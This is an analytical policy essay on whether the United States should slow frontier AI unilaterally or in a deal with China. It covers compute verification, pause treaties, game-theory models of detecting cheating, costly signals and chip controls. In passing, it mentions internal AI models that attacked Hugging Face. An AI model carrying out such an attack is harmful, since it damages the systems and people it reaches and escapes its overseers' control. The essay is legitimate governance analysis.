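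Countries have often avoided the problem by limiting only what they could count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could track, but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman regard those naval limits as the most successful of the period, while R Street cites them as a failure. They can both be right, because the limits were easy to check while in force but did not last. Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union also covered weapons that each could monitor without the other's help.

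The trade-off gets worse when the banned thing is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian, and when a country keeps other secrets in the same place. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants, but to check the bomb-making ban they might have to search many military bases for a small activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing.

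### Data centres, chips and training runs

A frontier data centre is hard to hide because it is large, expensive and uses a lot of electricity, so a government reveals little by admitting that it exists. Inspectors who count the chips inside learn how much compute the country has, which is sensitive but probably tolerable. Checking what the chips are doing is much more intrusive, because the same machines may hold model weights, training methods, customers' data and military work. Research ideas are the hardest to verify, since an engineer can memorise one and take it elsewhere.

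So R Street's claim mostly holds for research but is mostly wrong about buildings. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier developers need it. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that checking totals, such as how much computation went into a model or what share of the chips were used for training, would be enough.

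Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI agreements. He found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though he could not count failures that nobody discovered. Under weaker early systems, inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb. Secrecy was a serious obstacle, but the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if engineers develop ways to check chips without exposing what is on them and governments start with a limited system they can expand later.

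Secret data centres remain the worst problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims as one of the main challenges. Finding one secret data centre proves a violation, but no number of clean inspections can prove that none exists.

Promises about military AI raise different difficulties. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that inspectors could look for AI chips in a weapon and trace which functions they control. Software tools could then show whether anyone had changed the code after the visit. This might work for some drones, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let the other trace the wiring of its nuclear command system, because the system contains many other secrets.

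### Plan A and the MIRI treaty

Plan A, a recommendation in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is one of the most detailed schemes for a verified pause. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies must train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

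Each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would check that it did. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for 80,000 Hours, report that about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. They estimate that the first round of verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. They also report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open projects.

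That last claim is less comforting during a pause, when the covert project is trying to catch up with a frontier that has stopped advancing. In Gan's catch-up model, China's own research goes only as fast as 1.7 percent of American compute would allow, but China still catches up with a halted United States in a year because it copies so much. The missing 1 percent of the world's compute would be harder to use, since its owners would first have to secretly gather it in one place, but it isn't obviously too small to matter.

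In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the scheme would still require the two governments to trust the first declaration of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. The first declaration matters especially, because checking later inventories against it would not reveal that an undeclared chip was missing. Friedman also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the essential systems do not exist yet.

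The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, has drafted a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, which took about four times as many operations.

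Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, then move them into monitored sites. Outside those sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level.

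That margin would shrink as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. After three years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. They would therefore restrict research too, and check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. This is more feasible than it sounds, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Even so, R Street's objection is strongest against this part of the treaty.

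In the discussion of *AI 2040*, critics of Plan A argued that a much more efficient algorithm would make controlling data centres pointless. One reply was that Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. They accept both because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction intolerable. The "even if China cheats" argument alone cannot support either scheme, because a five-year pause that only the United States observed would leave China far ahead.

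### How much monitoring would a pause need?

Gan uses game theory to work out when two rivals would accept the cost of verifying a pause. He supposes that they agree to stop improving frontier AI for 36 months and gives each country the following payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
| --- | --- |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
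| It waits while its rival gets away with a secret advance | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0.

If monitors catch a secret advance in time, which happens with probability *q*, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up with the 1.0 from racing. Cheating is then worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. That falls to 2.5, the payoff from complying, when *q* is about 32 percent, so monitors can deter a rational cheater by catching roughly one attempt in three. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* relies on similar reasoning. A country that cheats on an agreement wants to stay hidden, so verification can deter it without making every secret computation impossible.

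"In time" means within the response window, the period between the start of a secret advance and the moment it becomes decisive. Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a cheater. The chance of at least one discovery in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, a 32 percent chance requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. If the window is half as long, *m* has to be twice as high for the same chance.

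Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation raises a country's payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so the country will accept a monitoring cost of at most 1.5. Cooperation can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating stays within that limit, which it does when the response window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating | Can cooperation hold? |
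| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.5 | No |

The window shrinks even though both countries comply and neither develops a better model. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. If China started cheating in month 24, it would have 16 times as much compute as at the start, while the American frontier would not have moved, so China would reach it in less than half the time it would have needed at the start. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that neither country would pay for enough monitoring.

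Cheaper monitoring helps a lot. If it costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then the pause is so close to its end that a cheater could not catch up before the United States restarted anyway.

The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and verify that they were doing it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a pause by about a third. In the game, the chance of catastrophe when both comply drops from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from complying to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. As a result, a window of 5.44 months is enough, and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

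### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring price for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The way they move is more informative.

He assumes that inspections cost 27, which covers resources but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Cooperation can start only if the total cost is below about 47. If governments valued their exposed secrets at three quarters of what the inspections themselves cost, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would be enough to rule out an agreement.

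A 32 percent chance of detection also leaves a cheater with a 68 percent chance of success. Those odds deter a government that calculates carefully and has the payoffs in Gan's model. They would not reassure an American president who thought Chinese leaders might be reckless, or might value victory more than the model assumes. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would cost 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

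In Gan's model, an agreement is easier to sustain while China is well behind, which is also when China has most reason to resent being frozen there. The window is initially as long as 12 months only because China relies so heavily on copying. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies have a sixteenth of American compute, which in the model would let China's own research run at a quarter of the American pace. That is close to a case in which cooperation ends around month 8. If China had as much compute as the United States, no agreement could start at the price Gan assumes, although one could start at half that price.

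Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive in itself. But if China cheated from the first day and the United States noticed nothing for 36 months, the United States would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, less than four months after restarting. Someone who cares only about who reaches that level first could tolerate much more cheating than this model allows.

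The threat to restart has to be believable as well. In Gan's game, the chance of catastrophe in a race is 40 percent, but in his broader scenario it is 80 percent. At that level, the United States would rather keep waiting than answer a Chinese breakout with a race, so monitoring would not deter China. The threat becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. People who think a race would almost certainly be fatal have the strongest reasons to want a pause, but they would also find it hardest to make the threat of a race believable to China.

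In Gan's game, verification makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Even with good monitoring, there is a second stable outcome in which both countries race because each expects the other to.

In the model, the window shrinks because compute grows, so a pause that froze the stock of chips as well as the frontier would keep it from shrinking. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion prefers a version of Plan A that restricts the supply of compute, though to slow algorithmic progress. Freezing the stock of chips would cost chipmakers and their customers a great deal, and inspectors would have to monitor chip factories too.

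Most of these measures need years of preparation. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly, so that an agreement is possible if both governments come to want one. China would also need convincing. Before the September summit, according to the Associated Press, an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Embedded evaluators who publish their findings would give Beijing some evidence of this, and the United States has reason to want them anyway.

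The policies discussed so far need very different amounts of information about China.

| Policy | What the US must know about China | Where it could find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, incident reporting, embedded evaluators | Nothing | Not needed |
| Testing for biological and cyber misuse | Nothing to adopt it; what Chinese open models can do, to judge how much American safeguards achieve | Tests of public models |
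| Slowing down alone, within the American lead | How far behind China is, how fast it is moving and whether it is hiding better models | Tests of public models, chip sales, satellites, spies |
| A somewhat stronger policy than is best alone | How likely China is to match it | Published Chinese rules, technical talks, intelligence |
| Human approval of every shot | Whether enemy weapons also wait for approval | Inspection of weapons and their software, which armies will resist |
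| A long mutual pause in training | That declared chips are not training banned models, that no large hidden sites exist, and early warning of a breakout | Chip accounts, inspectors in data centres, monitoring hardware, intelligence |
| A ban on some AI research | What thousands of researchers are working on | Interviews, whistleblowers and spies, with large gaps |

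## Would China respond, and does acting first give away bargaining power?

Even perfect verification would only show Washington whether China had matched an American step, without giving China a reason to match it. The "even if China cheats" argument may weaken China's incentive to do so in two ways. If the United States will act whatever China does, China gets the benefit of the American policy without doing anything in return. And a step the United States takes for its own good reveals little about its intentions towards China, because a hostile government would take the same step.

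### Free-riding

A US rule requiring developers to stop their models from helping anyone design a pathogen would also make people in China safer, because an epidemic would spread across borders. If Washington promised to keep the rule unconditionally, China would keep that protection even if it refused to adopt a similar rule. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing.

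For rules like this one, the problem is smaller than it looks. China would gain from guarding its own models whether or not the United States guarded American ones. American safeguards can increase that gain, because without them a terrorist blocked by a Chinese model could switch to an American one.

Free-riding matters more for restraint that China would not want for its own sake. In the earlier example about a policy's strength, restraint of strength *s* was worth 2*s* − *s*² to a country acting alone. Suppose both countries have these payoffs, and each unit of the rival's restraint adds 4 points to a country's payoff. Each would then choose strength 1 whatever the other did. The United States would like both to go to strength 2, and the result depends on how it asks.

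| What the US does | China's payoff at strength 1 | China's payoff at strength 2 | China's choice | US payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 1 whatever China does | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Goes to 2 whatever China does | 9 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Goes to 2 only if China does | 5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

If the United States goes to strength 2 unconditionally, China does better by staying at 1, and the United States ends up 1 point worse off than if it had also stayed at 1. If the United States goes to 2 only on the condition that China does too, China gains 3 points by matching. The United States should therefore keep strength 1 whatever China does and offer to go to 2 if China does the same.

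The United States gives away bargaining power by acting first only on the parts of a policy that it would not want unless China adopted them too. It never had bargaining power over the parts it wanted anyway. For example, if it threatened to stop testing American models for pathogen design unless China tested its own, Chinese officials would know that stopping would mainly endanger Americans.

A conditional offer makes cheating a problem again. If China promises strength 2 and secretly stays at 1, it gets 9 points instead of the 8 it would get by complying. If the United States finds out and drops back to 1, China gets 5. When the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating earns an average of 9 − 4*q* points, so China does at least as well by complying if *q* is 25 percent or more. At strength 3, undetected cheating earns 13 points and complying earns 9, so *q* has to be at least 50 percent for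 China to do as well by complying. It therefore makes sense to raise the strength in stages as monitoring improves.

### What a self-interested step reveals

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the United States, if AI gave it overwhelming power, would leave China's government alone. Seeing the United States test its models for pathogen design shouldn't change that estimate, because a friendly United States and a hostile one would both run the tests. But if the officials see a step that a friendly United States would take 80 percent of the time and a hostile one only 20 percent of the time, their estimate should rise to 80 percent.

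The more clearly a policy serves American interests, the less China can learn from it about American goodwill. Osgood accepted some risk in the gestures he proposed during the Cold War for a similar reason.

A self-interested step is still good evidence that a government believes the danger is real. Paying for a precaution to protect its own people is more convincing than recommending that precaution to a competitor. Sheehan wants talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks, and he thinks confidence in its intentions is unnecessary. To decide whether to copy a pathogen test, Beijing needs to know that the test works and that the danger is serious, but it doesn't need to believe that Washington means well. Goodwill matters more when the United States is far ahead and China has to guess what it would do with that lead.

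### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would not find it worthwhile. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use this idea to ask how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI would necessarily give any country that ability. But a rival that feared such a threat might attack first, so the United States could benefit from reassuring it. Restraint here concerns how the United States uses its AI, so it could build very powerful systems and still show restraint.

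They distinguish four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands** makes a promise more expensive to break. A president might make the promise publicly, so that voters and other governments would hold it against him if he broke it.
- **Sunk costs** fall due immediately, whatever happens later. Mobilising troops in a crisis is partly a sunk cost.
- **Installment costs** fall due later, again whatever happens. The upkeep of a foreign base is an example.
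- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the state gets some of the money back if it behaves as promised. The United States might place assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked a rival's sovereignty.

Sunk costs work badly as signals here. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 points to a restrained United States. An aggressive United States would gain the same 10 points, plus another 20 from dominating its rivals later. The restrained country would give up as many as 10 points for a signal that prevented the attack, but so would the aggressive one, so the signal wouldn't distinguish between them. Installment costs have the same problem.

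Tying hands could work if a country would lose more by breaking its promise than the 20 points that domination was worth. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to its reputation would be enough. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to a rival and made the country stronger, and a country that dominated the world would have less reason to care what other governments thought. Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising because the loss is material and doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval, though the deposit might have to be enormous.

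Patell and Guest describe two difficulties. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change. A new president may want different things, or the same president may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. So even a sincere promise may be a poor guide to what a country will do later. The Geneva channel of 2024, which did not survive a change of administration, was a mild example.

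By this reasoning, a testing rule does little to reassure China about domination, because it burdens the United States equally whatever the country later does with its power. Letting an evaluator publish findings comes closer to tying hands, since a company that broke a safety promise might face public criticism. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that always refused to help with it. But nobody knows how to make a system refuse so reliably, and a rival would want proof that the United States had no secret system without the restriction.

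Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China would attack only if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the United States would use AI to destroy its government. If China were sure that AI could provide that power and that the United States would get it, it would hold back only if it put the chance of misuse at 20 percent or less. But if it saw a 50 percent chance that such power was possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would obtain it if so, it would hold back even if it put the chance of misuse as high as 67 percent. Several weak signals together might then be enough to reassure China. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, and keeping up regular diplomacy so that rivals can see whether American aims are changing.

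Companies send signals too, even unintentionally. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military writers responded to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, by treating a private company's capabilities as an extension of American state power. Officials who think this way might give the United States some credit for a company's restraint, but they would also see its breakthroughs as a threat from the American government.

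### Should chips be part of the bargain?

Salib and Simon Goldstein propose threatening to throttle China's AI to get a mutual pacing deal. Their proposal rests on their view that China will refuse permanent second place. In an earlier essay, which recommended that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI lab, they explained that second place could mean facing annihilation in a war if the leading country's AI gave it unassailable military dominance. The obvious way to throttle Chinese AI is to cut off its computing power.

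Sheehan, by contrast, rejects trading looser chip controls for Chinese safety measures because he expects a government to carry out such a concession half-heartedly.

Both could be right, because safety work depends more on officials' willingness than pacing does. A cut in training compute slows a country's companies just as much if the officials who ordered it think it is foolish. But a resentful official can run a test for dangerous capabilities in a way that finds nothing, and an outsider would struggle to tell. So a threat is more likely to produce a slowdown than to produce careful testing, provided someone can verify the slowdown.

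The threat of chip restrictions also has to come with a believable promise to stop them if China signs a deal. If the United States would want the restrictions anyway, China will expect them whether or not it signs, so it gains nothing by signing. Unconditional benefits also give a rival no reason to cooperate, because it can free-ride on them.

Washington has not settled whether to take a transactional approach to China or enforce the controls robustly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes this choice and expects something in between. The November rule on remote access to chips could serve either approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for months for an action that would signal resolve, and got it hours before he left for the Shenzhen summit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with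 China* (2026). In the CNBC interview that Reuters reported after the summit, he talked about getting the restrictions in place. The report does not mention trading chips for safety measures.

The restrictions clearly hurt. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main technology index fell 13 percent in two weeks. The chips Washington is still willing to sell are a weaker inducement. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they may buy with a licence, because they are trying to build their own supply.

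China can hurt the United States in return. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China supplies rare earths for American missiles and drones, and many of the components in American data centres. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The more harm China's retaliation could do, the less Beijing will believe that Washington would carry out a threat of full throttling.

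### Maximum pressure

Chris McGuire led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden, and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. In his Council on Foreign Relations essay, he argues that Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get American technology. At the 2024 talks, he writes, the United States sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that China never had a shock like the Cuban missile crisis to change that view.

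McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. The United States could let China catch up and hope it kept its word, wait for a disaster to frighten both countries, or widen its lead. He favors widening the lead by closing every loophole in the chip controls, while holding talks only on safety. He thinks this could increase the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24 months. China would then have reason to want even modest limits on American AI, and would be more likely to keep an agreement because it would fear that superior American systems would detect any cheating.

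Under McGuire's plan, the United States would keep its chip controls rather than trade chips for promises, and the prospect of falling further behind would bring China to the table. That avoids the difficulty with a threat that never ends, but it means Washington would be offering limits on American AI in exchange for China's commitments. If the United States had already adopted those limits unconditionally, China would have nothing to negotiate for. McGuire's plan is therefore compatible with unconditional testing rules, but it is a reason to keep any deep slowdown conditional.

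A frightened rival may attack or race instead of negotiating. In the example based on Patell and Guest, if the United States has a 60 percent chance of obtaining overwhelming power, China holds back from attacking as long as it puts the chance of American misuse at 67 percent or less. If the chance of obtaining that power rises to 90 percent, the limit falls to about 44 percent. Maximum pressure therefore means China needs more reassurance, and McGuire's plan offers little. Even describing the situation as a race carries some risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

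McGuire thinks China is extremely unlikely to accept meaningful limits. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, claims instead that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI, partly because it is behind and partly because it intends to cheat (NIPP 2026). Both accounts are hawkish and start from China's weakness, but they reach different conclusions about whether it would sign an agreement. That should lower confidence in both, although neither would support a policy that relied on China's word.

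Events in the first weeks after the November rule fit more than one theory. China did not cancel the summit. Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. McGuire could point out that pressure had not ended the talks. But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, and an economist quoted in the article thought China wanted to stop further export controls.

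### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

Official Chinese statements support AI safety, but mostly in general terms. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged both countries to compete to make AI safer and to "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Amodei called for pacing in September. In November, Xi spoke to Trump about keeping AI under human control. His remarks, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes from Xinhua, neither endorse nor reject a slowdown.

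The closest thing to a Chinese reply on pacing is the commentary mentioned earlier, in which an account linked to Chinese state media wanted to see safety rules work on American companies before serious talks began. The commentary is not official policy and could be an excuse for delay. But meeting its condition would require the United States to go first, which it should do anyway under the "even if China cheats" argument.

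Chinese scholars have said more about what cooperation might look like. In the same May newsletter post, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic". She suggests narrower work, such as exchanges on how to evaluate models and "joint or parallel" exercises to rehearse for an AI emergency. She also worries that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. None of the scholars' proposals in the post would have either country slow frontier AI, but they all predate the September debate.

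Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions for cooperation: reciprocity, a bounded scope and openness to other countries. Her examples of reciprocity include exchanges on incidents, evaluation, deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, deepfake detection and ways to trace where content came from. An American testing rule could meet the reciprocity condition if the US invited China to write its own version.

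Her second condition is harder for Washington to meet. She wants cooperation to cover high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and she warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict civilian AI, open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. The November rule restricts cloud access to chips, so a Chinese official who shares her view could cite it as an example. Openness is easier to achieve because any country can copy a unilateral rule, as dozens copied the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, whereas other countries can join a two-country treaty only if both parties admit them.

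American actions can also give Chinese officials information and arguments to use at home. In May, researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank in Beijing, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to manage AI risks. Sheehan says China's policy community readily adapts good American ideas. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, thinks key groups may not engage with pacing until one of the two governments treats it as a priority, or at least as possible. A law would therefore probably influence Chinese officials more than an open letter from employees.

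A column republished by Jewish World Review reports that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The columnist thinks the main task is to persuade officials that "AI safety" is not another name for holding China back. An American rule helps with that only if it visibly burdens American companies. If the same announcement also tightens chip controls, Chinese officials will find it harder to argue for copying the rule.

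### Rules China adopted for its own reasons

China has regulated AI on its own initiative. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a model that could sway public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk that companies should test for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Regulators have since added labels for AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots, and Sheehan says safeguards for AI agents are emerging.

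This is good evidence that China will put burdens on its AI companies when it thinks it has something to gain. It is weaker evidence that China will match an American rule, because the early rules were mainly meant to control information. A model that refuses to discuss forbidden political topics can still help someone attack a power grid. The Interim Measures also exempt models that companies develop without offering them to the public in China, so they would not have required an assessment of an internal model like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

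Still, China already reviews models before release, and MacCarthy thinks it could easily adapt that review to cover safety. He also reported in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users. He writes that Chinese leaders fear the United States could use the models to attack China's networks, just as American officials fear Chinese use of American models.

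If China carries out that restriction, it will be an important example of a country making both itself and its rival safer, because terrorists will no longer be able to download the best Chinese models. Washington should welcome the precaution, but it will also stop American testers from downloading those models to measure how far behind China is. That will make it harder for the United States to decide how much to slow down.

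### The argument from Beijing

A Chinese official can apply the argument by asking which policies would be worth having even if the United States broke its word. Human control of nuclear weapons probably qualifies, because a false alarm could destroy China and the Communist Party wants to keep command of the army. China's commanders are more tempted than America's to automate retaliation, though, because their arsenal is smaller and an American first strike could destroy more of it. Registration and testing of public models also qualify, and China already has them.

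Testing for biological and cyber misuse should qualify too, since a terrorist or criminal with a Chinese model could attack people in China. Acting on bad results may hurt Chinese companies, though. Free downloads have made their models popular abroad, and the companies could lose users if a rule closed those models. Closing them might also help the companies earn more. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that giving models away makes it hard to earn money.

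China would want its companies to report serious incidents to its own regulators for the same reasons the United States would. But it might not want to share those reports with Washington, because a candid one could become evidence for a wider ban on Chinese models. American authorities are already moving to keep those models out of government agencies and companies, according to MacCarthy.

The United States can slow its AI development by giving up some of its lead, but China would have to fall further behind. In the simple version of Gan's model, China is six months behind and gets a fifth of its progress from its own research and the rest from copying. If China halved only its own research, the gap would settle at 6.75 months. China would give up little, but its AI would soon be improving as fast as American AI again. If China halved its copying as well, the gap would grow to 13.5 months.

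In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Whether this is true for China depends on what it expects to happen if it continues developing frontier AI. The table gives illustrative payoffs to China from a deep pause in training.

| China's situation | Both pause | Only China pauses | Only the US pauses | Neither pauses | When China should pause |
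| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It expects to catch up, and the deal freezes it in second place | 4 | −8 | 9 | 2 | Never |
| US controls throttle it, and the deal freezes it in second place | 4 | −8 | 3 | −4 | Chance of US compliance at least 80 percent |
| US controls throttle it, but the deal lets it narrow the gap | 7 | −8 | 3 | −4 | Chance at least 50 percent |

In the top row, China would rather carry on than pause even if it knew the United States would stop, because it could then take the lead. Throttling lowers what China can gain by carrying on, which turns the pause into a stag hunt. McGuire, Goldstein and Salib are counting on this effect. But China would still need to be 80 percent sure that the United States would comply, and a government under maximum pressure is unlikely to be that confident. Offering better terms as well lowers the threshold to 50 percent. With these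 numbers, better terms would not be enough without the pressure, since the 7 China would get from a joint pause is still less than the 9 it could get by taking the lead.

China would also have more to fear than the United States if the other side cheated during a pause. The American lead of several months would give the United States time to notice and respond if China secretly resumed training, but China would have no such buffer if the United States did. American companies also tend to keep their best models private for months, so Chinese testers would see less of American progress than American testers see of China's. A pause that Beijing could accept might therefore need more inspection of American laboratories than of Chinese ones.
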